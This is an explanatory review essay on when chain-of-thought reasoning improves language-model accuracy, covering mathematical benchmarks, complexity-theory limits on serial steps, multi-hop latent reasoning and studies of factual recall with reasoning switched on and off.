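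A more awkward possibility is that the models had already seen the benchmarks in training. A model that has memorised an answer can give it directly, so the gain from chain-of-thought looks smaller than it would on new questions. Sprague and colleagues reply that they included recent benchmarks and small models, which can memorise less, and that their review covers older models. They also point out that low direct scores on GSM8K-Hard make memorisation there unlikely. This is true but doesn't help much, because the gain on GSM8K-Hard was large anyway. Memorisation matters most for benchmarks with small gains, such as CommonsenseQA, which dates from 2019. The team didn't test for memorisation directly, so it may partly explain why those gains are small.

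### The equals-sign test

An average gain on MMLU or MMLU Pro could come from any of dozens of subjects, so the team first compared subjects for the two sizes of Llama 3.1. With chain-of-thought, the smaller model's accuracy on elementary mathematics rose from 46.8% to 88.4%. The larger model's accuracy on business questions in MMLU Pro rose from 44.0% to 67.8%. Many of these business questions turned out to involve calculations about money, so a question's subject was evidently not a reliable sign of whether it involved mathematics.

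The team therefore looked for a way to predict, for each question, whether reasoning would turn a wrong direct answer into a right one. They trained a simple statistical classifier on the words in each question and in the model's written reasoning. The "=" sign stood out as a predictor, and it predicted as well alone as the whole classifier did. So they divided the questions into those where "=" appeared in the question or the model's response and those where it appeared in neither.

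If a share *p* of the questions has the sign, the overall gain *G* is a weighted average of the gains in the two groups:

*G* = *p* × *G*(with "=") + (1 − *p*) × *G*(without "=")

The first term divided by *G* is the share of the total gain that comes from questions with the sign. For the larger Llama 3.1 on MMLU, this share was 94%, although only 10.6% of the questions had the sign. This is evidently the source of the paper's best-known figure, that as much as 95% of the gain on MMLU comes from such questions.

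The qualifier "as much as" matters because the share varied widely between models. The model with the 94% share gained only 1.9 points on MMLU in total, 1.8 of them from questions with the sign. The share for other models ranged from 9.8% for Llama 2 to 100% for the smaller Qwen 2, which lost accuracy on questions without the sign. Half the models were below about 62%. The result was much more solid on MMLU Pro, where around two-fifths of the questions had the sign and total gains were mostly above 7 points. For half the models, at least 89% of the gain came from questions with the sign.

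GPT-4o, for example, gained 4.2 points on MMLU from reasoning, of which questions with the sign contributed 2.4 and the others 1.8. About 10% of the questions had the sign. Dividing each contribution by its group's share of the questions gives a gain of roughly 23 points on questions with the sign and 2 points on the rest. But the small gain on the other 90% of questions made up over two-fifths of the total, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the mathematical questions matter.

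A deeper problem is that the sign may appear only in the model's response. That response came from the run with written reasoning, so the sorting depends partly on how the model wrote out its reasoning. For example, a genetics question might ask for the chance that a child inherits a condition from both parents. If the model writes "1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4", the question goes in the group with the sign. If the model explains the same inheritance in words, the question goes in the other group, even though it is just as symbolic.

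This makes the test partly circular. It shows that reasoning helps most when the model ends up writing equations, but the team wanted to show that reasoning helps most on questions that are mathematical to begin with. If a model writes an equation mainly when it has found a way to solve the problem, the group with an equals sign will include successes that might otherwise have counted towards the group without one. The equals sign is also an imperfect marker of mathematics, because it appears in computer code and a model can do a calculation in words.

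The circularity probably isn't severe. The share of MMLU questions with the sign was similar for all 14 models, between 8.3% and 10.9%, as one would expect if it depended mostly on the questions. The comparison of subjects doesn't use the models' responses, and mathematics came out near the top in that too. A cleaner test would sort the questions by their text alone, or have people label them in advance. Sprague and colleagues tried several kinds of classifier and chose one that also uses the response because it was the most effective.

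That choice limits the practical use of the test. The team suggests asking for reasoning only where it helps, to save the cost of the extra text. But a user can't use the equals sign to decide when to ask for reasoning if the sign appears only after the model has written it.

### Planning a solution and carrying it out

To find out why reasoning helps on symbolic tasks, the team divided solving a problem into two stages. In the planning stage, the model sets out the problem's quantities or statements and how they relate. In the execution stage, that plan is worked through to reach the answer. A model that answers directly has to do both without writing out any steps, while an ordinary chain of thought mixes the two.

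The paper illustrates this with a GSM8K problem. One person says there were 48 people, and another says that this overstates the number by 20%. If the second person is right, the true number times 1.2 is 48. The planning stage produces the expression 48/1.2, and the execution stage calculates the answer, 40. Taking 20% off 48 to get 38.4 would be a planning error, which accurate calculation would not fix.

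The team compared five settings, with worked examples in the prompt for each.

1. **Direct answer.** The model gives 40 or some other number with no working.
2. **Chain of thought.** The model explains in ordinary language that 48 is 120% of the true number, does the division and gives the result.
3. **Plan with a direct answer.** The model first writes a short Python program that would compute 48/1.2, then states the result immediately without working through the program.
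4. **Plan with a chain of thought.** The model writes the same kind of program, then works through it step by step and states the result.
5. **Plan with a tool.** The model writes the program, and a Python interpreter runs it.

For the logic benchmarks, the plan was a set of formal logic statements instead of a program, and the tool was Z3, an automated theorem prover. The team did not check whether the plans were correct. If the tool could not run a plan, they counted the answer as wrong on the mathematics benchmarks and picked an answer at random on the logic ones.

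They ran the settings on four models: Mistral 7B, two sizes of Llama 3.1, and GPT-4o mini. GSM8K-Hard contains GSM8K problems with larger numbers. The deductive questions from ContextHub ask what follows from given facts, and the abductive ones ask what would explain them. These scores are percentages, averaged across the four models.

| Benchmark | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Plan, direct answer | Plan, chain of thought | Plan, tool |
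|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 26 | 83 | 28 | 78 | 81 |
| GSM8K-Hard | 8 | 38 | 10 | 38 | 60 |
| ContextHub, deductive | 44 | 61 | 53 | 61 | 84 |
| ContextHub, abductive | 44 | 51 | 51 | 55 | 70 |
| FOLIO | 62 | 63 | 61 | 63 | 59 |

On GSM8K, models scored 26% when they answered directly and 28% when they wrote a plan and then answered immediately. When they also wrote out the steps of carrying out the plan, they scored 78%. The plan alone made little difference, so most of the improvement must come from carrying it out. This comparison is the main support for the team's conclusion that written reasoning helps mostly by letting a model carry out symbolic steps and keep track of the results. Wei and colleagues had found something similar with LaMDA, which did no better on GSM8K when it wrote only an equation before its answer.

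Execution explains the gain very well in arithmetic but only partly in logic. On the deductive questions, a plan followed by an immediate answer produced about half of the gain that a chain of thought did. On the abductive questions it produced all of the gain, although this average depends heavily on Mistral 7B, which rose from 22% to 47% with a plan alone. On FOLIO there was almost no gain to explain.

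The experiment also can't separate the stages completely, because in the third setting the model still writes a program before answering, rather than answering directly. The results show that a plan without worked steps isn't enough for arithmetic, but not how well the models plan when they write nothing.

If the benefit lies in execution, a program built for execution should do better still, and on GSM8K-Hard it clearly did. The larger numbers in that benchmark cut the score of ordinary chains of thought from 83% to 38%, but cut the score of plans run by a Python interpreter only from 81% to 60%. An interpreter divides large numbers as reliably as small ones, so something else must have caused the 21-point fall. The larger numbers may have led the models to write worse programs, or made some of the problems absurd.

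Sprague and colleagues describe chain of thought as "a poor (but universal) approximation" to a symbolic solver. How well the evidence supports "poor" depends on the benchmark. Models did better with a solver than with chain of thought in 12 of 20 pairings of model and benchmark. All four models did better with the solver on GSM8K-Hard and on the deductive questions, but only one did on GSM8K and none did on FOLIO.

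The failures on FOLIO came largely from translating the questions into formal language. Z3 could not run 47% of Mistral 7B's plans or 25% of GPT-4o mini's, often because the model had not followed the language's format. When a plan would not run, the team guessed among FOLIO's three possible answers. If a third of those guesses were right, GPT-4o mini must have got about 72% of the remaining questions right, slightly above the 70% it scored on all the questions with a chain of thought. The questions it could translate may have been easier, so this comparison doesn't settle which method is better.

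"Universal" is the stronger half of the description because a chain of thought needs no formal language and can tolerate a badly formed step, whereas one misplaced bracket may stop a solver. On GSM8K, where the numbers are small, these advantages were enough for ordinary chains of thought to score slightly higher than the interpreter.

The account also suggests why gains are small elsewhere. CommonsenseQA questions have no formal plan to carry out, so help with execution makes little difference. StrategyQA questions have several steps, but each is easy to carry out once the model has identified it. Sprague and colleagues concluded that prompted reasoning helps most on problems for which better tools already exist, and helps little where there are no such tools.

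This explanation fits their data, but they tested it only on mathematics and logic, not on commonsense or knowledge questions, where reasoning might help in some way unrelated to executing a plan. They also found no feature that predicted when reasoning would help on questions without mathematics. This leaves unexplained the small gains that GPT-4o and several other models made on MMLU questions without an equals sign.

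### How far the claim extends

According to the paper's title, chain of thought helps "mainly" on mathematics and symbolic reasoning. The introduction contains the stronger claim that it "only helps substantially" on mathematical, logical or algorithmic problems. Neither statement means that it never helps on other tasks, although people who cite the paper sometimes repeat the claim that way.

The claim is also limited to prompting. The experiments used models from 2024 or earlier that answered using a single chain of thought, and the review excluded models specially trained to write one, so the evidence does not cover reasoning models. The team expected that other methods might achieve more, and called for research on search, on several models working together and on models with more training in reasoning.

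Sprague and colleagues did not predict how far such methods would extend the benefit and left the question to later research. They thought a model might do better on non-symbolic questions if it learned particular ways of deliberating, such as eliminating the options in a multiple-choice question one by one. They also thought the text developers train models on might set a limit that teaching these ways of deliberating could not overcome.

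## The view that the number of dependent steps decides the gain

Sprague and colleagues attribute the gain on symbolic tasks to execution, meaning that a model does better when it writes out its steps and keeps track of the results. A rival explanation is that the gain depends on how many steps the model has to do in sequence, each using the result of the one before, whether or not the problem is symbolic. This would explain why PaLM gained nothing on one-step sums, which are as symbolic as longer ones.

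The two explanations lead to the same predictions for most benchmarks, because arithmetic and logic problems tend to take several dependent steps and multiple-choice knowledge questions tend to take few. Their predictions differ for a question such as "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?", which takes two steps in a fixed order but no arithmetic or logic.

### Why one forward pass can do only so many steps

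In a forward pass, each layer works on the output of the layer below, so a model with *L* layers can process the question in at most *L* sequential steps before it produces a token. A longer prompt makes this computation wider but never deeper (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026, *Ceiling of a Task*), because it gives each layer more to process in parallel without adding layers. Writing tokens lifts this limit because each new pass starts again from the first layer and can read the tokens already written, so a chain of thought of 200 tokens gives the model 200 passes in a row.

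In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) write a two-step task as *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *g* needs the output of *f*. In one of their tasks, *f* adds 100 to a number and *g* doubles the result, so 922 becomes 1022 and then 2044. A model could skip the intermediate number by computing 2*x* + 200. In another task, *f* maps a book to its author and *g* maps the author to a birth year, so *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* leads to John Boyne and then to 1971. No formula gives that year from the title, so unless the model has memorised the pair, it has to find the author in one layer and the year in a later one.

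Longer chains can also have shortcuts. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and someone shuffles the cups *n* times. Following the ball through the shuffles one by one takes *n* steps. A quicker method merges neighbouring shuffles in pairs, all at the same time, then merges the results in the same way until one is left. Eight shuffles then take three rounds, and a thousand take about ten. The number of rounds still grows with *n*, whereas a model's number of layers is fixed. With enough shuffles, any given model should have too few layers, unless there is a much faster method that nobody has found.

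### The theorems

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, made this intuition precise. They compared transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with standard models of computation such as circuits of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output, or the number of rounds it needs if every gate works as soon as it can. For inputs of length *n*, their results use these classes of problem:

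- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs each. The number of gates may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of *n*.
- TC⁰ also allows gates that check whether most of their inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count.
- NC¹ lets the depth grow with the logarithm of *n*, but each gate takes at most two inputs. The cup problem belongs here.
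- L contains the problems that a program can solve with working memory proportional to log *n*.
- P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time.
- P/poly contains the problems that circuits with polynomially many gates can solve, with a separate circuit allowed for each input length.

What a transformer can solve depends on how many tokens it may write before answering.

| Written steps | Merrill and Sabharwal | Li and colleagues |
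|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ | Nothing outside AC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Nothing outside L | Nothing outside AC⁰ |
| About *n* | Every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one reading of the input | Everything that a circuit of about *n* gates can compute |
| Polynomially many | Exactly P | Exactly P/poly |

The columns differ partly because Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of the model's numbers grow slowly with input length, while Li and colleagues keep it fixed in their main results.

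Li and colleagues prove the results in the lower rows by having the model simulate a circuit. Each written token records the output of one gate, and the next forward pass looks up the two values it needs to compute the next gate. A very short chain adds little because a circuit could try every possible chain in parallel without getting any deeper. If each token is a 0 or a 1, for example, a chain of ten tokens can take only 1,024 forms.

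These theorems rest on assumptions. If the precision of the model's numbers can grow with the input, the proof that written steps help with the cup problem assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. With fixed precision, the proof doesn't need that assumption, because the cup problem is known to lie outside AC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume slightly idealised versions of the model's attention and normalisation to show what written steps make possible. A proof that suitable parameters exist doesn't show that training will find them.

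Li and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on several such tasks. When combining rearrangements of five items, models without written steps mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5, while models that wrote out the partial results could solve the task. To test whether the extra training signal explained the difference, the team also trained models on the partial results without letting them write any down. These models still failed to combine rearrangements, but the same training was enough for adding numbers modulo 7, which a circuit can do in parallel, on reasonably long inputs, even in models with few layers.

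### What the theorems leave open about benchmarks

The theorems are asymptotic, so they describe what happens as the input grows without limit and don't give the length at which a commercial model should fail. GSM8K problems take between two and eight steps, and a model with 30 or 60 layers may be deep enough to do that many without a chain of thought. He and colleagues trained small transformers without a chain of thought and found that they were accurate on short inputs but failed on long ones. Models with more layers stayed accurate on longer inputs.

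A related theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu does allow us to calculate how long a prompt must be before failure is guaranteed. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) puts that length at about 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens for a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, while benchmark prompts have hundreds or thousands.

The theorems also concern the worst case, while benchmarks measure average accuracy. A problem lies outside TC⁰ if no suitable circuit solves every instance, but a circuit might still solve nearly all of them. He et al. therefore define a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit can reach. They prove that a transformer can't exceed this ceiling if its chain of thought is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as filler. For one version of the cup problem, the ceiling is known to equal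 the accuracy of guessing.

Nobody knows the best accuracy a model could reach on ordinary mathematics benchmarks without a chain of thought. When He and colleagues erased the chains of openly available reasoning models on MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of competition problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 points. But a model trained to answer from a chain may do worse without one than it would have done if trained to answer directly. The result shows how much these models rely on their chains, not that the problems are impossible without them.

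### Kurtulush's test on five benchmarks

The formal bound doesn't apply at realistic lengths, so Kurtulush used it only as motivation and tested whether benchmarks still show the expected pattern. Three models answered 800 questions from each of four benchmarks and all 164 programming tasks in HumanEval. For direct answers, Kurtulush asked for only the answer and cut off the output after a set number of tokens, while chains of thought could run to 2,048 tokens. Gains are given in percentage points.

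| Benchmark | Limit on direct answers | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 32 tokens | +68.0 | +59.9 | +53.9 |
| MATH | 64 tokens | +67.5 | +58.6 | +55.4 |
| MMLU | 32 tokens | +4.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| ARC Challenge | 32 tokens | +0.0 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| HumanEval | 256 tokens | −28.7 | +9.1 | +23.2 |

Kurtulush had preregistered the hypotheses after seeing only the smaller Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU. One hypothesis was that written reasoning would lower MMLU scores, but it did not. The HumanEval results are hard to interpret because 256 tokens are enough for a whole short program, and a program is itself a series of written steps.

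This table doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, since the benchmarks with many steps are also the mathematical ones. Kurtulush reports a rank correlation of 0.66 between depth and gain, but depth takes only two values in that calculation, one for mathematics and programming and one for MMLU and ARC. The comparison within each benchmark is more useful. Kurtulush sorted GSM8K problems by the number of calculator steps in their solutions and MATH problems by an estimate based on the number of equations. These are the larger Qwen's accuracies, in percent.

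| Steps | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, with reasoning | MATH, direct | MATH, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2 | 97.9 | 45.5 | 88.3 |
| 2–3 | 53.8 | 94.8 | 31.0 | 88.4 |
| 4–6 | 18.0 | 91.5 | 21.7 | 85.1 |
| 7 or more | 7.1 | 92.9 | 15.4 | 82.7 |

Direct accuracy drops steeply as the steps increase, while accuracy with reasoning drops only a little. The small drop is about what compounding errors would cause. By Gwern's formula, *P*ⁿ, a model that gets each written step right 98% of the time gets all eight steps right about 85% of the time (0.98⁸). The same rate gives 98% for one step, 94% to 96% for two or three, and 89% to 92% for four to six, which is close to the GSM8K column. The last row of that column is higher than predicted but covers only 14 problems. Compounding also limits the gain. At 98% per step, a model would solve a 50-step problem only 36% of the time, so the gain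 could be no more than 36 points.

Kurtulush reports the same trend for HumanEval, but those figures conflict with the paper's main results. The direct scores for the depth groups imply about 16% overall, while the main results list 62.2% for the larger Qwen. The depth-group scores for GSM8K and MATH do match their overall scores.

The step-count explanation doesn't easily fit the results for one-step problems. The larger Qwen gained about 43 points on them in both GSM8K and MATH, but only 2.4 on MMLU, where Kurtulush also counted every question as one step. The model had room to gain more on MMLU, since it got 18% of the questions wrong when answering directly. The counts may be too crude, because a single calculator step can involve long multiplication, and a word problem must be understood before anyone can calculate. If so, they don't measure the number of dependent steps, which is supposed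 to decide the gain.

The study has other weaknesses. It covers only three models, all small by current standards. Kurtulush assigned each benchmark a type of computation from the theory and had another language model label 964 questions independently. The two sets of labels had a kappa of 0.293, below the target of at least 0.7 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Agreement was 96% on GSM8K and 1.5% on ARC. Memorised answers may also have hidden a gain on MMLU and ARC, as they may have in Sprague and colleagues' study. Memorisation is less of a concern on GSM8K, because the gains stayed between 59 and 66 points on variants with new names and numbers.

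### Questions that combine several facts

Multi-hop questions are a better test because their steps depend on one another but aren't mathematical. Sprague and colleagues classified MuSiQue, a multi-hop benchmark, as soft reasoning, where they expected little gain. If the number of dependent steps decides the gain, models should do badly on multi-hop questions when they answer directly, even if they know every fact involved.

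Press and colleagues found this in GPT-3 models in 2022 and called it the compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick define the gap as the share of questions a model gets wrong among those for which it can do each step separately. On four tasks, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, but it did not improve between the models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

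They also compared reasoning models with ordinary models of the same generation. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, but the difference was smaller between DeepSeek-V3 (41%) and DeepSeek-R1 (31%). A model that writes out two facts it knows should show almost no gap. However, the prompts gave only ten input-output pairs, so a model also had to guess the task, and one of the four tasks was arithmetic.

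Later tests use ordinary questions. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built questions from chains of up to six facts in Wikidata, a public database, and kept only those whose facts the model could recall one at a time. With reasoning off, the large open models DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron got 37% to 64% of two-fact questions right and no more than 12% of those with four or more. A model that wrote down each fact correctly would get nearly all of them right, so the potential gain at two facts is roughly 36 to 63 points. This is an estimate, because the team didn't run the questions with reasoning on.

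The same experiment shows that the number of steps isn't the only factor. When the prompt supplied the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 decoy chains, all three models got every two-fact question right and at least 94% of three-fact questions. The number of dependent steps was the same, but the models no longer had to retrieve the facts from memory. Models can still fail when the facts are in the prompt. Given a random network as a list of links, the models could almost always name a direct neighbour of a point, but could name a point exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. Each point had about three neighbours on average, so the models had several paths to follow and had to rule out points that were also direct neighbours.

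Smaller models can fail even on a single path. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests models of up to 8 billion parameters. Its prompts give three people's birth years and say who else was born in the same year as each of them. The models repeated stated birth years almost perfectly. When they had to work out the birth year of one of the other people, none reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing, though some reached about 50% on the shortest prompts.

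Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, wrote questions designed to be hard to answer by memorising or guessing, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. These are the direct-answer scores, in percent.

| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
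| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

All the models scored at or near chance on four-fact questions. The Gemini figures are less certain because Google doesn't let users turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of its answers for it and counted as wrong any response that came back with reasoning, but some reasoning may have gone unreported.

One of Greenblatt's comparisons comes close to separating the two explanations. When the task was to add two recalled numbers, such as a person's age at death and the number of plays Shakespeare wrote, Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right without written reasoning and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0%. When the models had to name the chemical element whose atomic number was the sum, accuracy fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. The models could usually do the arithmetic, which is the symbolic part, but they usually failed when they had to use the result to look up another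 fact. This fits the step-count explanation much better than the symbolic one.

Other results from the same post suggest that retrieval matters too. Opus 4's score on two-fact questions rose from 31% to 52% when Greenblatt chose better-known facts. Adding a count from 1 to 300 after the question raised the score from 17% to 31%, and the scores in the table were measured with this count. The count contains no intermediate results, so the improvement can't come from written steps. The extra tokens give the model more parallel computation, which may make the facts easier to retrieve.

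Direct answers have improved since. In September 2026, Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 home-made prompts, each answered at least 20 times. One question starts from Belgrade's airport, which is named after an inventor. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra got this right every time and Sol 30% of the time. In harder versions, the model first has to identify Belgrade from a description. Astra's accuracy was 70% when the description started from the Danube, 62% when it started from the city of Ulm, and 20% when it started from Albert Einstein's birthplace. Each extra step lowered the score, but by very different amounts. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps and Sol's at two or three. The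 test was informal but useful, because the questions were new.

Astra may also have a different architecture. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, Raschka discusses reports that it is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers repeatedly before producing a token. Looping adds depth without adding text, so if models need a chain of thought because their depth is limited, looping should reduce that need. Subramani thinks looping may explain the improvement, perhaps because the model gets several chances to retrieve each fact.

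Researchers have also looked for the intermediate fact inside models. *MicroLens* (2026) examines Gemma 3, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters, as it names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The word "Texas" becomes readable at the last token of the prompt in layer 23, three layers before "Austin". Replacing the internal signal for Texas with the one for California changes the answer to Sacramento. The model answered 25 of 46 such questions about American cities correctly. In most of its errors, it named the state instead of the capital, such as "Florida" for Tampa. It may have run out of layers before finding the capital, or it may have misread the question.

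But a model doesn't always need two steps to answer a two-step question. When a small Llama 3 model had to give the Spanish word for another word's opposite, Khandelwal and Pavlick found the intermediate word inside the model. When the same model had to give the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director, even when the answer was right. The model seems to have gone straight from the film to the year. Counting the steps a person would take can therefore overestimate the depth a model needs.

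How a model learned the facts also matters. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models fine-tuned on invented facts could not combine two of them without written reasoning, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew, even though the number of steps was the same. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) attributes the failure to fine-tuning storing a fact in a form the model can state but can't use as the input to another lookup. When the new facts were stored differently, the model combined them more often than it combined its original knowledge. The number of dependent steps clearly limits direct answers, but so does the model's access to what it knows. If access is a separate limit, written reasoning might help even when a single fact answers the question.

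## The view that reasoning also helps models recall facts

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested models on more than 2,000 simple facts and found that written reasoning made a large difference. Answering a simple factual question, such as which band played its first gig at a particular club, takes one step and no calculation. Written reasoning should make little difference to such a question if it helps only with symbolic work, or only by giving a model more steps in a row.

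The study by Calderon and colleagues is the strongest evidence against the view that chain-of-thought prompting helps only on symbolic tasks. Unlike Sprague and colleagues, who tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions, Calderon's team made the models produce each fact unaided and checked whether each model had learned it.

### Encoded facts and known facts

Suppose a model fails to answer "Oasis" when asked "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" It may never have learned the fact (an empty shelf), or it may have learned it but be unable to retrieve it (a lost key). One wrong answer isn't enough to tell which, so the team asked several questions about each fact.

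To test whether a model encodes a fact, researchers give it the opening of the Wikipedia article that states the fact, cut off just before the answer, and have it finish the sentence. They also try the same opening followed by a question. Both prompts resemble the model's training text, and the fact counts as encoded if the model passes either version. They turn reasoning off because the model might otherwise work out the answer from other things it knows.

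The model must pass four questions without the article's text to count as knowing the fact. Two are direct questions that follow the article's order, such as where Oasis played their first gig. The other two are reverse questions, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. In each pair, one question is worded like the article and the other uses everyday language.

The model answers every question eight times, and another model marks the answers. The grade for a question *q* is

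*g*(*q*) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

and the model passes if the grade is above 0.5. Partly correct answers and refusals don't count either way. With three correct answers, one incorrect, two partly correct and two refusals, the grade is 3/4, or 0.75. Each fact then gets one of five profiles:

- Encoding failure: the model neither encodes the fact nor knows it, even with reasoning.
- Recall failure: the model encodes the fact but doesn't know it, even with reasoning.
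- Direct recall: the model encodes the fact and knows it without reasoning.
- Recall with thinking: the model encodes the fact but knows it only when it reasons.
- Inference without encoding: the model fails the encoding test but knows the fact when it reasons, perhaps by deduction or a good guess.

Because this definition of encoding depends entirely on behaviour, the team can test commercial models whose internals they can't inspect. But a model might finish a sentence correctly by guessing from the text before it, which the team tried to prevent by choosing facts that are hard to guess. The test could also miss a fact that the model has stored.

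The standard for knowing a fact is also stricter than the standard for encoding it. A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of two questions, but knows it only if it passes four out of four. If it had an independent 90% chance of passing each question, it would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66% (0.9⁴), even though every question was equally easy. Questions about the same fact aren't independent, so this example exaggerates the effect, but some of the gap between encoding and knowing must come from the definitions. The benefit of reasoning can't come from the definitions, because the model answers the same four questions with and without reasoning.

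### Thirteen models on Wikipedia facts

The team's benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, and the team used Google Search to discard any with more than one right answer. Reverse questions often needed an extra detail to have only one right answer. For example, many films may have premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the question has to ask which film directed by Paola Cortellesi premiered there.

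They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI and collected about 4.5 million answers. Seven were reasoning models, whose thinking mode they switched on and off. For the other six, they used chain-of-thought prompting. The table gives the percentage of facts with each profile for six of the 13 models.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
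|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about a quarter of all the facts even though it had encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall about a third. Reasoning recovered 58% of these facts for Gemini 3 Pro and 64% for GPT-5. Across the seven reasoning models, reasoning recovered between 40% and 65% of the encoded facts that the model couldn't recall without it, but less than 20% of the facts the model hadn't encoded.

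GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, recalled more facts than GPT-5 did with its thinking mode off, although both encoded about 95% of the facts. GPT-5 may therefore be unusually weak in that mode, which would inflate its gain from reasoning. This can't explain the whole gain, because GPT-5 with reasoning still recalled about 17 percentage points more of the facts than GPT-4.1. The comparison is rough, since the two models differ in more than reasoning.

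Calderon and colleagues also conclude that making a model larger helps it store more facts but doesn't necessarily help it recall them. Their figures for Gemma 3 support only the claim about storage. The smallest version could recall about 10% of the facts it encoded, with or without reasoning, and the largest could recall 59%. Recall failures rose as a share of all facts because the larger models had many more encoded facts to recall.

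The researchers note that the high encoding rates may not hold outside Wikipedia, which is a likely source of training text for all these models and covers fairly prominent subjects. The threshold for counting a fact as known matters less. At the five other thresholds they tried, frontier models still knew over 10% of the facts only when they reasoned.

### Facts that reasoning loses

The profiles count a fact as direct recall if the model knows it without reasoning, even if the model gets it wrong when it reasons. The 21.5% of facts that GPT-5 recovered therefore does not subtract the facts it lost by reasoning, and the net gain must be somewhat smaller.

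Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, ran five sizes of Qwen3 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with the thinking mode on and off. They counted how often turning it on changed a wrong answer to a right one, and how often it did the reverse. The shares are percentages of all questions.

| Size of Qwen3 | Right when answering directly | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Gain |
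|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 24.70 | 12.32 | 5.38 | +6.94 |
| 4B | 39.79 | 12.15 | 5.83 | +6.32 |
| 8B | 52.18 | 11.74 | 7.50 | +4.24 |
| 14B | 59.11 | 10.45 | 6.75 | +3.70 |
| 32B | 61.19 | 10.22 | 6.27 | +3.95 |

Reasoning helped at every size, but it also made some right answers wrong, which cancelled out between two-fifths and two-thirds of the corrections. In the 8B model, reasoning changed about one in seven right answers to wrong ones. The chains of thought in these cases often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "but I'm getting confused". The team argue that when a model is unsure of a fact, thinking for longer gives it no new evidence and may lead it to confuse one person or place with another. In mathematics, by contrast, the model can derive the answer from the premises in the question.

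### Rare facts and reversed questions

Failure to learn obscure facts explains only a small part of the strongest models' difficulty with them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the fifth of Wikipedia pages with the fewest views and the fifth with the most. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without reasoning, however, it recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

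Reasoning added 20.1 points on the rare facts and 11.3 on the popular ones, narrowing the gap between them from about 21 points to 12.5. The team take this to mean that reasoning helps most where direct recall is weakest. That is true in percentage points, but the model had also missed many more of the rare facts to begin with. Reasoning recovered 73% of the popular facts the model had missed and only 55% of the rare ones, so missed rare facts were still harder to retrieve.

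Reversing a question also makes recall harder. Berglund and colleagues called this the reversal curse, after finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer "A" when asked what B is. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the questions were direct and 74% when they were reversed. Reasoning added 12 and 19 points respectively, narrowing the gap to 2 points. It recovered about 70% of the missed facts in both directions. The models also picked the right answer from four options about as well for reversed questions as for direct ones, so they seem to store the link in a form that works both ways.

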